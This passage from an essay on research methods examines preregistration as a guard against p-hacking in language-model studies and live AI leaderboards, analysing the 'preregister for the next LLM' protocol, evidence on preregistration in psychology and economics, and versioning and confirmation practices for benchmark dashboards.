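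Horton and colleagues have a point that a chance result should not survive for long if anyone can repeat the test for a dollar. However, a sceptic who reruns the published prompt will confirm the gap even if it exists only under that prompt. The sceptic also needs a reason to rerun the test and access to the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. Cheap experiments also weaken the case against registration, because they make a fresh confirmatory sample affordable.

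A related objection is that openness can replace registration. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that researchers can rule out p-hacking by disclosing their stopping rule, exclusions and measures, justifying unusual choices, sharing data and reporting robustness checks. On a dashboard that automatically publishes every conversation, these steps would rule out much of the p-hacking, but they fail when someone runs conversations elsewhere and uploads only some of them. Vaccaro makes a similar point about shared code, which lets others reproduce the final analysis but does not reveal the analyses the researcher abandoned.

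*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written partly as a dialogue, raises the possibility that preregistration makes p-hacking worse. Researchers who have publicly committed to an idea may become more attached to it, and they would have to rewrite the registration to study why the idea failed instead. The dialogue includes no measurements, so this is still a conjecture.

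### Registering before the next model exists

A researcher cannot have searched for a favourable result on a model that nobody has released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, build a protocol on this:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register all of them, together with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
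3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers.

They tested the protocol on two tasks with no true effect. In one, a model judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so they assumed the true share was zero. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, but a hypothetical researcher wanted to show that this happened more often.

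The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations included leading instructions, worked examples and different sampling settings. The team counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. It then checked whether a configuration that produced a false effect on one model also produced one on the next model with usable answers. The third and fifth rows below are calculated from the published results.

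| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | 50% |
| Results that reached the bar | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False effects that failed to carry over | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Expected failures if each result were unrelated to the one before | 88% | 76% |
| Failures in the preregistered run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

Fourteen of the models came out before the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026. The next eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Six of seven false effects did not carry over to it. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5 days, for the next model.

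The protection was somewhat weaker when a cunning researcher registered the configuration that had worked best so far, but at least 60% of the false effects still failed to carry over. When all the models came from one company, at least 50% failed to carry over, although some of those groups were small. Limiting the plan to one company also lengthens the wait. Based on the release dates in the study, the wait for the next OpenAI model would have averaged about 38 days.

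### New model or fresh noise?

The 73% for the food diaries is less impressive than it looks. A model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A second, independent set of guesses, even from the same model, would therefore miss that threshold 69% of the time. The actual results varied a little less than random guesses would and missed it 76% of the time. As expected of noise, a false effect on one model was almost no help in predicting whether the next would show one.

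The preregistered run does not settle the matter either. If each of its six food-diary effects had an independent 69% chance of failing to repeat, there would be a 40% chance that at least five would fail. All seven false effects in this run came from GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and say that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but every starting case comes from that model. The conclusion is the same when GPT 5.3 is the starting model, which gives five false effects, none of which carries over.

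The 53% bar is also well below statistical significance. The team calculated that a one-sided test at p < 0.05 would need 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team chose the lower bar so that small shifts would be visible with 100 pairs, but as a result the food-diary experiment mostly tracks small fluctuations.

To separate the effect of a new model from that of fresh data, the team would have needed to retest each false effect on the same model with new pairs. Two of its configurations, Zero-Shot and Low Top-p, come close to this, but they use the same pairs. They share a prompt and a temperature of 0, at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so the one setting that differs should hardly matter. They produced too few false effects to show whether the new model or the fresh data matters more. Of the five under Zero-Shot,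 four recurred on the same model under Low Top-p and none on the next model, which seems to favour the protocol. Of the seven under Low Top-p, however, four recurred on the same model under Zero-Shot and five on the next model.

Thomas and colleagues added true effects of 55% or more, then compared retesting on the next model with retesting on the same model using resampled pairs. They detected the effect again about equally often either way. The protocol therefore seems to lose little power, but the comparison did not include the case of no effect.

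The peer reviews provide better evidence that the new model itself matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at a time, it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written, depending on the settings. The next model with usable answers labelled none. A drop from 13% to zero in 100 reviews would almost never happen by chance, so this was a quirk of one model, and fresh reviews would probably not have removed it. Some configurations also produced false effects for several models in a row. False effects carried over in 26% of cases, more than twice the 12% expected if the results were unrelated.

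Testing on a new model helps detect a false effect when the prompt exploits a weakness of one particular model. If the false effect is noise, fresh data from the old model should work as well. Neither a new model nor fresh data helps if the models share a bias. Adding worked examples to the food-diary prompt produced eight false effects, and five of them carried over to the new model.

Most of the protection comes from committing to one configuration. Of the 18 models with usable food-diary results, 15 had at least one configuration that reached the bar, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then tried all 11 configurations would usually have succeeded. Thomas and colleagues make the same argument, noting that four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked. Using an unreleased model always adds proof that the researcher committed before seeing the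 data.

A researcher could still register many plans in private and reveal only the successful one. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo.

### Claims about one particular model

In both of these tasks the language model is a measuring instrument, and the claim is about reviews or diets. On most dashboards the claim is about the model itself. If the maintainer says that model A gives in more often than model B, a test on A's successor can't confirm or refute that. The successor may not give in because the original finding was false, or because the developer has fixed a real fault. If the successor also gives in, that supports a claim about the whole family of models but doesn't make A's own rate any more certain.

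The protocol does suit the dashboard's judge. The maintainer can register that the next eligible model to be released will relabel all the saved conversations. If the gap disappears, it probably depended on how the old judge labelled them. Relabelling cannot correct for chance differences in the conversations themselves, because both judges label the same ones.

To test a claim about A, the maintainer needs new conversations with A. An outside party could write the questions after the registration date, so that nobody could have tested them before then, much as nobody could have tested an unreleased model. A simpler safeguard is to have the software start the test at an announced time and publish every conversation as it finishes. The maintainer could still have tried similar questions in private, but could not choose among several finished tests.

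Even a confirmed result may no longer hold after an update. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends restricting conclusions to the versions and dates tested. Later updates cannot falsify a claim such as "Model A gave in more often than model B between 1 and 30 November."

### What preregistration has achieved elsewhere

Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but one of the cited studies did not find this. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 compared with 0.36), but the difference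 was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

Earlier comparisons had found larger differences. One, described by van den Akker and colleagues, found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Journals review registered reports before data collection and promise to publish them whatever the result, so the 44% reflects the removal of publication bias as well as the effect of a fixed plan. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of preregistration.

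Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it. In the published version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) add that registrations often have no such plan, or too little detail to constrain researchers.

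Psychologists' plans have similar gaps. *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors* checked plans for six basic items, such as the expected results and the measures. Almost half lacked at least one, according to Bielefeld University, where one of the co-authors works. But graders can be too strict. In a separate study of 300 preregistrations, the lowest-scoring AsPredicted plan got 8 out of 100, yet Data Colada, a blog on research methods, examined it and found it fairly informative.

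Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) began with 38 plans for studies in one psychology journal. They set 11 aside because the plan was hard to identify or lacked basic details. Researchers followed the plan completely in two of the other 27 studies, disclosed every deviation in one, and did not fully disclose at least one deviation in 24.

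| Part of the plan | Studies with undisclosed deviations |
|---|---|
| Statistical analysis | 48% |
| Exclusion criteria | 44% |
| Sample size | 19% |

Many deviations from a preregistration are harmless. One study, for example, reported 81 children instead of the planned 80, and disclosed it. But choices about exclusions and analysis can most easily turn noise into a finding. Hypotheses change as well. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed the direction of one.

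Researchers may be silent partly out of fear. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of the researchers who had never preregistered worried that deviating from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered said they had run into this problem.

*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on Gelman's blog, describes the retraction of a prominent paper that reported high replicability for studies done with rigorous methods. One of the journal's reasons was that the measures and analyses behind the main claim had not been preregistered, although the paper had said they were.

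The evidence therefore supports detailed plans that someone checks, and gives little reason to trust a registration merely because it exists. Checking should be easier on a dashboard than in psychology, because software can enforce much of the plan. For example, it can block unregistered prompts or apply the exclusion rule before anyone sees a score.

### What a live dashboard could commit to

A dashboard can keep changing if its rules have dated versions and every score is labeled with the version that produced it. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The models were the same, but the new test was harder. A reader who compared the two scores without knowing the versions would have concluded that the best models had lost about a third of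 their ability.

Anyone who makes a claim from a live page should keep a frozen copy of the data. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, does this for a gallery of models that uses the same index. The page gives the date of its data, 2 November 2026 in one version, and the software checks the exact model name and index version before it updates a score. A maintainer can go further and publish a hash of each snapshot, which is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a single character.

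A log of changes helps readers interpret a jump in the scores. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that on 8 July Google's Android Bench added eight models, archived six and moved to a new testing framework, so readers comparing June and July scores can take the new framework into account. But maintainers log a change after deciding on it, so a log does not stop them from choosing the change that gives the most interesting ranking. Preventing that requires rules set before the scores are known.

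ForecastBench, which tests how well models predict future events, has several such rules. Models respond before the outcomes are known, so nobody can tune a forecast to the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new model to the leaderboard. This keeps the model's noisiest scores off the leaderboard in the weeks when it attracts the most attention. ForecastBench also ranks models without extra tools separately from those with any enhancement. Outside teams submit on fixed dates two weeks apart, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

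The forecasting site Metaculus nearly separates monitoring from confirmation. Alongside a running leaderboard, it has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots every quarter. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four of these comparisons, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and says the method stayed essentially the same. The professionals won all four, with p-values of 0.036, 0.079, 0.001 and 0.00001. Publishing the nonsignificant result (0.079) avoids the exaggeration that comes from reporting only significant ones.

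The example dashboard could combine these practices in a staged plan. The maintainer would label the daily page "monitoring". Whenever one day's gap reached p < 0.05, the software would immediately run 800 new conversations with each model, using the registered prompts and exclusions. The maintainer would announce a finding only if these new conversations alone showed a significant gap in the same direction.

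If two models are equal, the second stage reduces the chance of a false finding in 30 days from 79% to about 4%, because a false alarm now counts only if a false confirmation in the same direction follows it. Over a year, the chance is still 37%. Requiring p < 0.01 at the second stage reduces the one-year chance to about 9%, but keeping the same power then takes about 50% more conversations.

The 800 conversations give an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 6 points. At the per-task costs given earlier, each confirmation would cost about $50 to $5,200, and a maintainer would have to run one or two a month even if the models were equal. A maintainer who cannot afford a fixed sample of 800 could register an anytime-valid test and stop as soon as it crosses its threshold.

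Testing on the same day can catch a fault that lasts only a day or two, such as the one in Claude Code in January. But if overloaded servers caused the alarm, they may also affect the confirmation test. The announcement should therefore describe only the model's behaviour on that day. A second registered test a week later can show whether the gap lasts.

The plan also needs a rule for handling flaws and deviations. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* never edits a registered file, even after finding a real flaw, and the original remains the reference for every experiment run under it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of a language model, goes further. Before the fourth study, the team registered a plan with its hash and a rule that any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only".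 A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on any of that study's hypotheses. This is a severe penalty for what may be a small deviation, and a maintainer might prefer to downgrade only the claims it could have affected. Either rule removes the temptation to decide how much a deviation matters after seeing which result it would undermine.
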